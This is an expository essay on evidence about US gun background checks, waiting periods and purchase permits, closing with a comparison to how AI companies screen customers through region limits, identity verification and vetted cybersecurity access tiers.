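The comparison group is Washington, D.C., and the 18 states that already had equivalent laws, most of them for at least four years. Their trends show roughly what would have happened elsewhere without the Act, because a stronger economy or the fading of the crack epidemic would have affected both groups. If gun homicide fell by 1.0 per 100,000 people in the 32 "treated" states and by 0.8 in the comparison group, the Act's estimated effect under this method, known as difference-in-differences, would be only the extra 0.2.

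Ludwig and Cook did this with a regression covering every state *i* and year *t*:

*Y*ᵢₜ = *b*₀ + *b*₁*X*ᵢₜ + *b*₂*T*ᵢₜ + *d*ᵢ + *g*ₜ + *e*ᵢₜ

- *Y* is a death rate, such as gun homicides per 100,000 adults.
- *X* stands for measured conditions that changed at different speeds in different states: alcohol consumption, poverty, income, urbanisation, and the population's age and racial make-up.
- *T* equals 1 in the 32 treated states from 1994 onwards and 0 everywhere else.
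- *d* is a fixed effect for each state, which accounts for lasting differences such as Louisiana being more violent than Vermont.
- *g* is an effect for each year, which accounts for changes common to the whole country.
- *e* is whatever remains unexplained, and *b*₀ is a constant.

The key result, *b*₂, is the change in the treated states minus the change in the comparison states after these adjustments. It should be negative if the Act reduced deaths. Ludwig and Cook compared 1990–1993 with 1994–1997 and gave more populous states more weight.

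The method assumes that the two groups' rates would have moved in parallel without the Act. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the rates moved in parallel before the Act took effect. For victims under 21, the gap between the two groups' gun homicide rates grew from 0.82 per 100,000 in 1985 to 2.27 in 1993. For adult victims, the two groups' rates had moved closely together, so Ludwig and Cook based their estimates on adults.

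The researchers would have preferred to select cases by the killer's age, since dealers could not legally sell handguns to anyone under 21, but death records give only the victim's age. The victim's age is a reasonable substitute because killers and victims tend to be of similar ages, but using it means the main results leave out any teenagers whom the Act saved.

John Lott's earlier estimate used victims of all ages and only ten months of data from after the Act. He found that, relative to other states, those where the checks were new had a 2.3 per cent fall in murder, which was not statistically significant, and significant rises of 3.9 per cent in rape and 3.7 per cent in aggravated assault. Ludwig and Cook argue that including young victims probably biased such comparisons, because homicide rates among the young were already diverging between the two groups of states.

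The table gives Ludwig and Cook's main estimates of *b*₂, in deaths per 100,000 people of the ages shown, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The last two columns split the treated states by whether the Act also lengthened the wait for a handgun, according to Ludwig and Cook's classification.

| Outcome | All 32 treated states | 27 with a longer wait | 5 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun homicide, 21 and over | −0.12 (−1.12 to 0.88) | −0.24 (−1.23 to 0.75) | 0.67 (−0.49 to 1.84) |
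| Other homicide, 21 and over | −0.22 (−0.52 to 0.08) | −0.26 (−0.55 to 0.03) | −0.01 (−0.28 to 0.27) |
| Gun suicide, 21 and over | −0.32 (−0.73 to 0.10) | −0.36 (−0.81 to 0.09) | −0.07 (−0.85 to 0.71) |
| Gun suicide, 55 and over | −0.92 (−1.43 to −0.42) | −1.03 (−1.58 to −0.47) | −0.17 (−1.09 to 0.75) |
| Other suicide, 55 and over | 0.38 (−0.04 to 0.80) | 0.43 (−0.02 to 0.87) | 0.08 (−0.52 to 0.67) |

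Leaving out New York and California, where crime fell unusually fast in the 1990s, barely changed the overall pattern. Leaving out 1993 and 1994, when people may have been anticipating the law or still adjusting to it, also made little difference.

### How large an effect on homicide could the study have missed?

The central estimate for gun homicide is close to zero, but its interval is wide. Relative to the average state's rate in the 1990s, about 5.9 gun homicides a year per 100,000 adults, the interval runs from a 19 per cent fall to a 15 per cent rise. A version of the model that estimates proportional changes gives a slightly narrower interval, from a 14 per cent fall to a 13 per cent rise.

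The treated states had roughly 85 million adults aged 21 or over, so the interval in the table extends from about 950 fewer gun homicides a year to about 750 more, with a central estimate of 100 fewer. This result is hard to reconcile with the Act having cut adult gun homicide by a quarter, but it is consistent with the Act saving several hundred lives a year, or none. In a later lecture, Cook said that the law "seems to have been a failure" but might have saved "a couple hundred" lives a year, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Study Shows Brady Bill Had No Impact on Gun Homicides*.

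The figures for other homicides cast doubt on even the figure of 100. If fewer dangerous people had guns, gun homicide should have fallen relative to other homicide, such as stabbings and beatings. In the proportional model, gun homicide fell by 1 per cent in the treated states relative to the comparison states, while other homicide fell by 6 per cent. Neither change is statistically significant, but there is no sign of an effect specific to guns.

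Ludwig and Cook also estimated how large a fall in homicides they should have expected. Authorities in the treated states refused about 44,000 handgun buyers in 1996. In the study of felons whom California refused in 1977, later arrests for violent crime were fairly uncommon even among the buyers, and only 3 per cent of those arrests were for homicide. Applying those results to the 44,000 refused buyers gives eight fewer homicides. If homicides made up 3 per cent of arrests for violent crime, eight fewer homicides would mean about 270 fewer such arrests, or six for every 1,000 refusals.

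That projection may be too low. The later California study of violent misdemeanants implies up to about 50 fewer people arrested per 1,000 refusals over three years, though that count includes arrests for carrying a gun illegally. If 3 per cent of those arrests would also have been for homicide, the projection becomes 44,000 × 0.05 × 0.03, or 66 lives saved for each year's refusals. The study of the Act could not have detected an effect of this size either. The Act would have had to reduce gun homicide by about one per 100,000 adults, or around 850 deaths a year, for the estimate to be statistically significant.

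We should therefore expect no visible fall in homicide if refusing a dangerous buyer works about as well as the California research suggests. In December 2000, Garen Wintemute, who led much of that research, wrote to the journal about Ludwig and Cook's study. Wintemute (2001), in the same journal, pointed to the lower arrest risk of misdemeanants who were refused guns, which is compatible with Ludwig and Cook's result.

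The projection excludes two possible benefits. Some prohibited people may not have tried to buy a gun because they expected to be refused, and traffickers may have found it harder to buy guns for resale. Either benefit could be larger than the effect on the people who were refused.

### Trafficking between states

Supporters of gun control objected that the Act might have reduced violence in the comparison states too. If it disrupted the trade in guns from Mississippi to Chicago, for example, Illinois benefited and so doesn't show what would have happened without the Act.

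Suppose the Act changed gun homicide in the treated states by *D* through their own buyers and by *S* through the supply of trafficked guns, and changed it in the comparison states by *C* through trafficking. The regression measures *D* + *S* − *C*. If reduced trafficking saved as many lives per head in both groups, *S* and *C* cancel out and the estimate excludes that benefit entirely. If it saved more lives per head in the comparison states, the estimate understates even the direct effect, *D*.

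The bias could also run the other way. In 26 of the 32 treated states, in-state dealers had first sold most of the guns used in crimes, so a tighter supply might have helped those states more than the distant places to which they exported guns. Ludwig and Cook had no direct evidence on which group gained more.

They answered the objection in a Charlotte Observer article, *Has the Brady Act been Successful?*, which called the evidence for a nationwide benefit "sketchy at best". Homicide had been falling since 1991, three years before the Act took effect. Gun homicides and other homicides fell by about the same proportion during the 1990s, so whatever reduced the others probably explains much of the fall in gun homicides. Guns accounted for 65 per cent of homicides in 1991 and 66 per cent in 1997. If trafficked guns had become scarce enough to save many lives, that share should have dropped.

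This reply is persuasive against a large effect but weaker against a small one, because something else could have been pushing the gun share up at the same time. Given the Chicago traces, the most likely explanation is that some benefit did reach the comparison states but was too small to see in the death rates.

### Dealers' records and private sales

Felons already had a reason to avoid dealers before 1994, because dealers had to record every handgun buyer's identity. Ludwig and Cook suggest that the risk of being traced may have kept most convicted felons away. Cook and Ludwig (2013) note in *The Limited Impact of the Brady Act* that only about one-fifth of prisoners surveyed in the 1980s, when most states had no check, had got their guns directly from a licensed dealer. Their study therefore measures what a search of criminal records added to a system that already had signed forms and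 identified buyers. A check might achieve more in a market where buyers had previously been anonymous.

Cook and Ludwig find it most compelling to explain the result by the fact that the Act did not cover private sales. The study tested a rule that covered only some sellers, so it can't show what would have happened if private sellers had also had to run checks. The National Rifle Association nonetheless presented the homicide result as more evidence that gun control doesn't work. However, extending checks to private sales would not stop the many killers who could pass one.

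The study also covers only the interim scheme. The permanent one may work better or worse, but it is harder to evaluate because it began in every state on the same day, which leaves no obvious comparison group.

### Suicide and the waiting period

Ludwig and Cook looked separately at people aged 55 and over because that group has a high suicide rate but comparatively few gun owners. Older people who want to shoot themselves are therefore more likely to have to buy a gun first. Gun suicides in this group fell by 0.92 per 100,000 in the treated states relative to the others, or about 6 per cent. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because the estimate is more than three and a half times its standard error. That holds even though the researchers tested many outcomes, one or two of which might look significant by luck.

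Suicides by other methods rose by 0.38 per 100,000, which would offset about two-fifths of the fall in gun suicides. That leaves a net fall of 0.54 in total suicides per 100,000, with an interval from 1.27 fewer to 0.19 more. The treated states had roughly 25 million residents aged 55 or over, so the central estimates amount to 230 fewer gun suicides a year and 95 more by other means. Soon after publication, Ludwig and Cook told newspaper readers that the Act had probably saved lives. But in 2013 they wrote that they had found no discernible effect on the overall suicide rate, which fairly describes the figures for adults of all ages.

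Gun suicides fell only in the 27 states where buyers also had to wait longer, which suggests that the wait prevented suicides that a check alone would not have. If so, the benefit may have ended in 1998, when the federal waiting period ended.

However, the comparison with the other five states is weak evidence for this. Five states is a small sample, and the intervals for the two groups overlap so much that the difference between them could be due to chance. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, also reviewed the state statutes and concluded that three of the five, Minnesota, Rhode Island and Washington, already had background checks before the Act. If so, those three don't test the effect of background checks, and only Colorado and Utah in the group gained a check without a longer wait.

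### A new classification of the states

Luca and colleagues disagreed with Ludwig and Cook's coding of 16 states. North Carolina, for example, had required a permit to buy a handgun since 1919, and Tennessee already had a check and a 15-day wait. Under the new coding, six of the 32 treated states gained no check, but Nevada, which Ludwig and Cook had put in the comparison group, gained one. Only 19 states gained a waiting period, and five of those had it for only part of the interim scheme.

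Counting states where nothing changed as treated makes a policy look weaker than it is, but the correction for background checks is small. If about a fifth of the treated group gained no new checks, the original estimate of −0.12 for gun homicide would become about −0.15, which is still close to zero.

The larger change came from estimating the effects of waiting periods and background checks separately. For 1990 to 1998, Luca and colleagues found that waiting periods reduced adult gun homicide by 17 per cent. Background checks had no clear effect, with an estimated rise of 3 per cent and an interval from a 9 per cent fall to a 17 per cent rise. Using all changes in state law since the 1970s, they again found a 17 per cent reduction from waiting periods. They calculate that waiting periods prevented about 750 gun homicides a year in the 16 states, plus Washington, D.C., that had them in 2014.

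A 17 per cent reduction is hard to explain by angry people cooling off. In the 2016 survey of prisoners, only about one in seven of those who had a gun during a homicide had got it from a retail source. Even if all of them had bought it days before the killing and a wait had stopped every one, gun homicide would have fallen by only about 14 per cent. The survey leaves out killers who then shot themselves, and a wait may also hinder traffickers, whose hired buyers have to make a second trip. But the true effect is probably nearer the lower end of the interval, about 5 per cent.

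The estimate also depends on the choice of model. For the Brady years, the fall is only about 10 per cent, and not statistically significant, if the regression has no separate term for checks and no control variables. Most states gained the wait and the check together, so separating their effects depends heavily on a few states, such as Pennsylvania and Ohio, that gained only the check. In the longer series, the estimate drops to about 12 per cent when the model includes a separate trend for each state, and it also shrinks when small states count as much as large ones.

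A 2018 study by Edwards and colleagues in *The Economic Journal* found no consistent relationship between purchase delays and homicide, according to the magazine Guns & Ammo (2020). RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) still rates the evidence that waiting periods reduce total homicides as moderate, the same rating it gives the evidence on gun suicides.

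### Recent studies of waiting periods

Research since 2023 has concentrated on suicide, and most of it supports waiting periods. In *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026) used county death records from 1959 to 2019 to estimate that a waiting period reduces gun suicides by 12 per cent. They found no sign that people switched to other methods. Edwards and colleagues had earlier estimated a reduction of 2 to 7 per cent.

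Some of the new study's more detailed results can't be right as stated. Hadah and colleagues report a fall of 25 gun suicides per 100,000 among people aged 55 and over, but Ludwig and Cook's figures imply that the entire rate for that age group in the 1990s was about 15. The results for states that repealed their waiting periods are also odd, because gun suicides rose by 4.5 per cent after repeal while other suicides, which a gun law should hardly affect, rose by 12.6 per cent. Something else was probably increasing suicide in those states. It is also unclear which age group benefits most, since Donohue, Cai and Ravi (2023) found the effect mainly among younger people.

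*Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (Arnold and Priestley, 2025) gives a smaller estimate. Using county records from 1991 to 2019, it finds that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5 per cent and all suicides by about 2 per cent. The reduction came from counties more than 50 miles from any state without a waiting period, with no significant fall in closer counties. People there may have crossed the state line to avoid the wait. Dealers can't legally sell a handgun to a resident of another state, so these buyers would have needed a rifle or shotgun, or a private seller. Border counties may differ in other ways, but cross-border buying would produce this pattern, which suggests that a drive of about an hour deters some people.

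## State laws that check private sales or require permits

Cook and Ludwig thought the most compelling explanation for the weak national result of 1994 was that the Brady Act did not cover private sales. If they are right, gun deaths should have fallen in states that also require checks on private sales. Researchers who studied those states one at a time have mostly found no clear fall. States where a buyer must first get a permit seem to have done better, but most of the evidence for this comes from Connecticut and Missouri.

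### Checks on private sales

States that require checks on private sales usually make the buyer and seller meet at a licensed dealer's shop, where the dealer runs the check as if he were selling the gun himself. Most studies of these laws use the synthetic control method. Researchers take a weighted average of several states without the law, choosing the weights so that the average death rate closely matches that of the state they are studying before its law changed. They treat any later gap between the two rates as the law's effect.

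California began checking nearly all private sales in 1991, under the same law that stopped violent misdemeanants from buying guns. *California's comprehensive background check and misdemeanor violence prohibition policies* (Castillo-Carniglia, Kagawa and colleagues, 2019) compared the state with 32 others and found no net change in gun homicide over the next ten years. This is consistent with the lower arrest rates that Wintemute and colleagues found among the misdemeanants whom California refused, because there were too few refusals to change the state total much. The Wintemute results imply that 1,000 refusals prevent roughly 1.5 homicides. At that rate, the 1,099 refusals of people under 35 in 1991 would have prevented one or two killings in a state that had several thousand a year.

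Indiana and Tennessee show what happened when states dropped such a requirement. Both stopped requiring checks on private sales in 1998, though dealers still had to run the federal check. *Repeal of Comprehensive Background Check Policies and Firearm Homicide and Suicide* (Kagawa, Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues, 2018) estimated the difference in gun homicide after repeal at 0.7 per 100,000 residents in Indiana and 0.4 in Tennessee. Ordinary variation could have produced differences of that size, so the study found no evidence of an effect. However, 0.7 per 100,000 is about 45 deaths a year in a state as populous as Indiana, so the study could have missed an important effect.

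These laws date from a time when criminal records were much less complete, so newer laws might work better. *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states* (Kagawa, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2023) examined laws that took effect between 2013 and 2015. In Colorado, Oregon and Washington, gun homicide rates differed from those of the synthetic states by only 0.09 to 0.18 per 100,000 a year. The researchers could not build a well-matched synthetic state for Delaware. Oregon had 0.80 fewer gun suicides per 100,000 than expected, but that result changed with the choice of model.

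Homicides are rare enough that a modest effect is hard to see in one state, so Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues (2026), in *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies*, turned to robberies and assaults with guns in the same four states plus Vermont. On average, the laws were followed by 0.5 more gun robberies per 100,000 people than expected (95 per cent interval from 9.7 fewer to 8.4 more) and 0.4 more gun assaults (from 8.7 fewer to 10.9 more). The typical rate of gun robbery was about 30 per 100,000, so the interval runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of more than a quarter. These crimes are more common than homicide, but they also vary more from year to year. Police reporting is patchy too, and the worst-affected state was missing more than 60 per cent of its data on gun assaults.

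These laws were never likely to have a large effect. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that 15 per cent of gun homicides involve a gun that a prohibited person got from an otherwise law-abiding private seller, that half of those sellers obey the new law, and that half of the buyers they turn away find a gun elsewhere. Gun homicide would fall by about 4 per cent, or 0.15 per 100,000 in a state with a rate of 4. Kagawa and colleagues could not distinguish differences of that size from natural variation in Colorado, Oregon and Washington.

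Studies that pool many states are more favourable. Charbonneau and colleagues list four that link private-sale checks to lower homicide and two that do not. One of the four is *The Impact of State Firearm Laws on Homicide and Suicide Deaths* (Siegel, Pahn and colleagues, 2019), which covers all 50 states from 1991 to 2016. But some states check private buyers at the point of sale and others do so through a permit, and if a study groups the two, an effect of permits may look like an effect of point-of-sale checks. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) separated them using data from 1976 to 2022. Permit requirements were associated with 18.3 per cent lower gun homicide rates, while universal checks alone were not associated with a reduction.

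### Whether private sellers comply

A private-sale law cannot work if people ignore it, and the change in the number of background checks gives some idea of how many people comply. In the 2015 national survey, 22 of every 100 buyers had no check. If the same were true in a state before its law, and all 22 then went through a dealer, checks would rise from 78 to 100, an increase of 28 per cent. The real increase would be smaller because most of these laws exempt some transfers, such as gifts between close relatives, but even half that increase should be noticeable.

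Researchers counted background checks in Colorado, Delaware and Washington and found a clear rise only in Delaware. Charbonneau and colleagues cite this as a sign that the laws did little to change how people bought guns. They also cite the 2019 National Firearm Survey, in which 22 per cent of owners had got their latest gun without a check, and note that this happened even in states that required one. In California, the researchers named poor compliance, incomplete records and the lack of a permit requirement as possible reasons for their result, according to a university press release that the company Fenix Ammunition republished.

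Poor compliance would be unsurprising. A dealer keeps records for ATF to inspect and can lose his licence, but two acquaintances who skip the check leave no record of the sale. Some private sellers may not know that the law applies to them, and Charbonneau and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how many know it does. The sellers who comply are probably those who would have hesitated to sell a gun to a felon anyway.

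Weak compliance makes the homicide results harder to interpret. Many people in Colorado and Washington seem to have ignored the laws, so the researchers were measuring the effect of passing a law, and their results are little help in predicting what would happen if private buyers underwent checks. Supporters of these laws can reasonably ask for better enforcement, but a legislature deciding whether to pass one should expect compliance similar to that in other states unless it has a plan to improve it.

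### Permits in Connecticut and Missouri

A permit-to-purchase law requires a gun buyer to apply first to the police or another public authority. The authority checks the buyer and issues a permit, which the buyer must show to the dealer or private seller. The check covers the person instead of the sale, as when an AI company verifies a customer's profession before giving them access to riskier capabilities.

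Connecticut began requiring permits for handguns in 1995, and Missouri repealed a similar requirement in 2007. McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, in *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide* (2020), compared these two states with Maryland and Pennsylvania, which had extended handgun checks to private sales without requiring a permit. They built a synthetic control for each state, using data from 1985 to 2017. OrthoAtlanta's *Gun Licensing Laws Help Keep Murders, Suicides Down*, a news report on the study, gives these estimates:

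| State and change in law | Period | Gun homicide | Gun suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, permits introduced | 1996–2017 | −28% | −33% |
| Missouri, permits repealed | 2007–2016 | +47% | +23.5% |
| Maryland, private sales checked | 1997–2013 | +17.5% | – |

McCourt and colleagues found no consistent effect from the private-sale checks in Maryland and Pennsylvania. The permit results are more persuasive together than either would be alone, because gun deaths fell where a state introduced permits and rose where a state abolished them. Some other influence could explain one of these changes, but anyone who doubts that permits caused them needs a different explanation for each state.

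The size of the effects is much less certain. An earlier study of Connecticut by Rudolph and colleagues, which covered the years up to 2005, estimated that gun homicide fell by 40 per cent. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of such research, notes that Rudolph's team found a smaller reduction when they compared the same states by difference-in-differences, the method Ludwig and Cook used. Estimates based on more places are also smaller. Siegel's is 18 per cent, and Crifasi and colleagues' 2018 study of urban counties linked permits to an 11 per cent reduction.

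This pattern is to be expected when researchers have data from few states. Murphy and Morral (2026) explain in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* that a study with little data can miss a real effect, but when it finds a statistically significant one, it is likely to exaggerate the size. Only a large estimate stands out from the noise, and a large estimate is often a modest effect increased by chance. Hardly anyone believes that checking private sales raised gun homicide in Maryland by 17.5 per cent, so that estimate is probably mostly error. Error of that size could also account for a good part of the larger Connecticut estimate.

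A margin of error is also hard to calculate for a result from one state. Researchers often run a placebo test instead, in which they pretend that each comparison state changed its law and see whether any of these false effects is as large as the real one. The fewer the comparison states, the more likely the real effect is to rank first by luck. With the 39 comparison states in the early Connecticut study, that chance is one in 40, or 2.5 per cent. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws*, a study of suicides among young people, had only 13 comparison states for the permit repeal, so even a first-place ranking would have a probability of one in 14, or about 7 per cent, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

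Both states also changed in other ways. Connecticut passed a law in 1999 allowing police to take guns from people who threaten to harm themselves or others, and later used it more often. The economist Mark Gius, who used data from 1990 to 2017, credited that law with reducing homicide in Connecticut. It was in force for most of the years in which McCourt and colleagues credit permits. Both laws may have helped, but researchers can't separate their effects with data from a single state. In Missouri, suicides by young adults using methods other than guns had already risen above the synthetic state's rate by 2006, the year before the repeal. Some other factor was apparently increasing suicides there, and it may also have raised gun suicides.

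Siegel's national comparison depends less on Connecticut and Missouri, but he acknowledges that levels of violence may affect which laws a state passes. *Association of firearm purchaser licensing laws with intimate partner homicide* (Oliphant, Crifasi and colleagues, 2025) studies those two states again and adds Maryland, which later introduced permits, and Michigan, which partly repealed them, but it still covers only four states.

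Much of the permit research comes from one group of researchers, which might also raise concerns about bias. Daniel Webster and Jon Vernick, both of Johns Hopkins University, helped write the early Connecticut study, the first study of Missouri's repeal and the 2020 comparison. But they also helped write the studies that found no effect from private-sale checks in Indiana, Tennessee, Colorado, Oregon and Washington, which suggests they were not determined to find that gun laws work.

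### Why a permit might do more than a check

Researchers have suggested several reasons, all of which concern how thorough the process is. The applicant often has to appear in person, and some states take fingerprints. The authority can spend longer on the check than the FBI, which has three days before a dealer may sell. Someone buying for a criminal may also not want to go to the police first. No study has measured these factors separately, and two states are far too few to do so, but other evidence gives some idea of how much each could contribute.

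Fingerprints would expose prohibited people who use counterfeit documents like those GAO's undercover investigators used, though nobody knows how many do. They would also keep eligible buyers from being mistaken for felons with the same name, which is a good reason to take fingerprints even if they prevent no crime.

Extra time to finish checks probably explains little of the 28 per cent fall in gun homicide. In recent years the FBI has referred between 3,000 and 4,200 sales a year to ATF because it found after the time limit that the buyer was prohibited. If stopping these sales had the same effect per sale as the California refusals, it would prevent about six homicides a year nationwide (4,200 × 0.0015). Some buyers whose checks the FBI never finishes are also prohibited, but their number would have to be enormous to account for the fall.

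The delay might matter more because someone who must wait days or weeks for a permit can't buy a gun in the middle of a crisis. A permit may therefore work partly as a waiting period. That would fit the fall in gun suicides in Connecticut, since many people who kill themselves with a gun must have been able to pass any check. If delay is the cause, a state could get the same benefit from a waiting period, without requiring fingerprints or a visit to the police. But a reusable permit delays only the holder's first purchase, and the wait doesn't protect someone who already has a gun.

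Deterring straw buyers could have the largest effect on homicide, since each may supply several criminals. The 1999 traces are consistent with this, because New York requires a licence to buy a handgun and most of New York City's traced handguns came from other states. But the traces also suggest that a permit law may partly move the trade to other states. That would limit the benefit in any one state, and a national permit might do better.

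Permits may also be easier to enforce in private sales. The seller only has to ask for the buyer's permit, whereas under a point-of-sale law both of them have to go to a dealer. Charbonneau and colleagues expect private-sale checks to be especially hard to enforce without permits. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have compared how often private sellers comply under the two systems.

### RAND's ratings

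The most thorough review of this research is *The Science of Gun Policy* by RAND, a research organisation. RAND (2026) published the fifth edition in January and says that it is the last one scheduled. It draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, summarises its ratings, which cover research published up to the end of 2024:

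| Law | Outcome it may reduce | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks by dealers | Gun homicide | Moderate |
| Checks extended to private sales | All homicide | Moderate |
| Permit to purchase | Gun homicide and all homicide | Limited |
| Permit to purchase | Mass shootings | Limited |

The lowest rating is "inconclusive", and The Trace (2024) reports that few combinations of a law and an outcome get a higher one. A "limited" rating can rest on one sound study with a significant result. A "moderate" rating means that at least two studies support the conclusion and none contradicts it (The Trace, 2020). The top rating, "supportive", requires several good studies that agree, and no law in the table has that rating.

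These ratings describe the amount and consistency of the evidence, not the size of the effect, so private-sale checks can be rated higher than permits even though the estimates for permits are larger. The "moderate" rating for private-sale checks is still surprising, because most single-state studies found no clear effect. Presumably RAND does not treat those studies as contradicting the ones that found a reduction, since they are usually too imprecise to rule one out. If so, the rating is defensible, but someone who sees only the word "moderate" may not realise how many studies found no clear effect.

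RAND says the new edition gives it more confidence that permits may reduce both gun homicide and homicide overall, though it still rates the evidence as only "limited". Rosanna Smart, who co-directs the project, told The Trace in 2024 that weak evidence does not mean a law is ineffective or not worth trying. This is especially true of laws that only a few states have changed.

Gun-rights groups object mainly to who funds RAND's review. Second Amendment Foundation's *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report* says that RAND paid for the review itself until 2018, and that the philanthropists Laura and John Arnold have paid for it since. RAND names their organisation, Arnold Ventures, as the review's funder. NRA-ILA's *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026) makes the same complaint and dismisses most public-health research on guns as "junk", but also uses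 RAND's "inconclusive" ratings as evidence against bans on semi-automatic weapons.

The history of the ratings does not fit the suspicion very well. In 2018 RAND rated the evidence that background checks reduce gun suicide as moderate. In the 2020 edition, after the Arnolds had begun funding the work, it lowered its ratings for both gun suicide and violent crime to inconclusive. The gun industry's association, NSSF (2020), noted the change with approval.

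The review's age will become a bigger problem than its funding. Charbonneau and colleagues' results on gun robbery and assault came out in February 2026, too late for the last edition. No sixth edition is planned, so people may keep quoting RAND's "moderate" rating for private-sale checks for years, whatever newer studies find.

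## Whom AI services screen, and against what criteria

Gun checks and permits start from a legal list of people who may not have a gun. No government keeps a list of people who may not use AI, so each company writes its own criteria and decides who meets them. In late 2026 the leading companies ask little of most customers, but a lot of anyone who wants full help with hacking or advanced biology.

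A Brady check approves the buyer unless it finds a reason to refuse him. But the programmes for security testers and biologists give applicants extra access only after they have shown who they are and why they need it.

### Country, ownership and nationality

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lists the countries where developers may use its models through the API, and warns that it may block or suspend accounts used elsewhere. Google publishes a similar list for its Gemini models.

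Location is a weak criterion on its own because a company can open a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, complained that Chinese companies were doing this. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it barred organisations controlled from unsupported countries, wherever they operate, including any majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. Anthropic argued that governments such as China's can force these organisations to share data or help intelligence services, and that the organisations might use Claude to develop competing models.

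The closest thing to an official list of barred customers is the US Treasury's sanctions list, which names people and organisations with whom Americans may not do business. AI companies have to obey it. The Treasury also treats a company as sanctioned if listed people own half or more of it, a rule much like Anthropic's. The list covers terrorists, arms dealers and officials of hostile governments, but very few ordinary criminals.

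The US government briefly tried to screen by nationality. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that officials feared users could get around the safeguards on Fable's ability to find software vulnerabilities. The firm calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. According to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*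 (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

A gun dealer could have followed such an order, because the background check already covers citizenship. An AI company can only enforce rules about facts it has collected. Even knowing every account holder's nationality would not have been enough, because a business may build a product on Claude and pass along requests from thousands of its own customers.

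### Age, identity and past conduct

OpenAI deactivates some accounts because of the user's age. The owner can send in an identity document and usually gets an answer within a few hours, according to OpenAI's *What happens after I submit my ID for age verification?*

Anthropic and OpenAI check the identity of only some users. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may have to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. The user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a similar process for certain products and models. Businesses may also have to supply official registration details and undergo "compliance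 or risk screening".

OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to open several accounts under one name. When OpenAI introduced these checks in April 2025, the same document could verify another organisation after 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

This kind of identity check is like a gun dealer looking at a buyer's driving licence without then running a background check. It establishes that a customer is Jane Smith, but not whether Jane Smith has a conviction for computer fraud. It may still deter people who don't want their names attached to their requests, and it gives investigators a name to start from.

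A customer's own history on the service is the record most directly relevant to misuse. Anthropic bans users for repeated violations of its rules, among other reasons, and lets them appeal to its safety staff through a form. But a new customer has no history, and a banned user may return under another name.

### Vetted access for security work

AI services have a hard time screening security work from the request alone, because defenders and criminals need many of the same things. A penetration tester, who attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, may want working attack code just as a thief does. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore block some of these requests from ordinary users and relax the safeguards for customers they have vetted.

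OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and the company later added higher tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak. The table summarises its tiers, as OpenAI describes them, alongside those in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it is for | What the applicant must show |
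|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Verified identity or business, a description of the work, basic account security |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing attack code | The same, plus professional credentials and stricter security, including staff background checks |
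| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids | The same, plus authority to test such systems and a reason why the Red Team tier is not enough |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work | For individuals: age 18 or over, verified identity, a paid plan and a physical security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing attack code | Stronger verification and a separate approval |

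Daybreak Red also gives access to models that OpenAI built for security work. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires an additional approval. The companies decide on their own which applicants to approve, except that Anthropic reviews every application for its top tier with the US government.

An established testing firm can qualify for the Red Team tier with a single recognised credential, such as accreditation from the industry body CREST. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ two certified testers, and produce a recent report, contract or client reference.

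OpenAI requires users to sign in with a small physical device that is hard to copy, to guard against someone stealing or borrowing a vetted account. It also considers signals such as the condition of the applicant's computer, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

The companies still take the applicant's word on some points. A Red Team applicant attests that it runs background checks on staff, and its administrator can then add people from the named team without a new application. Before 1994, federal gun law similarly relied on a buyer's signed declaration. A registered business has more to lose by lying than an anonymous shopper did, but one dishonest employee could still misuse the access or lend it to a friend, much as a straw buyer passes a gun to someone else.

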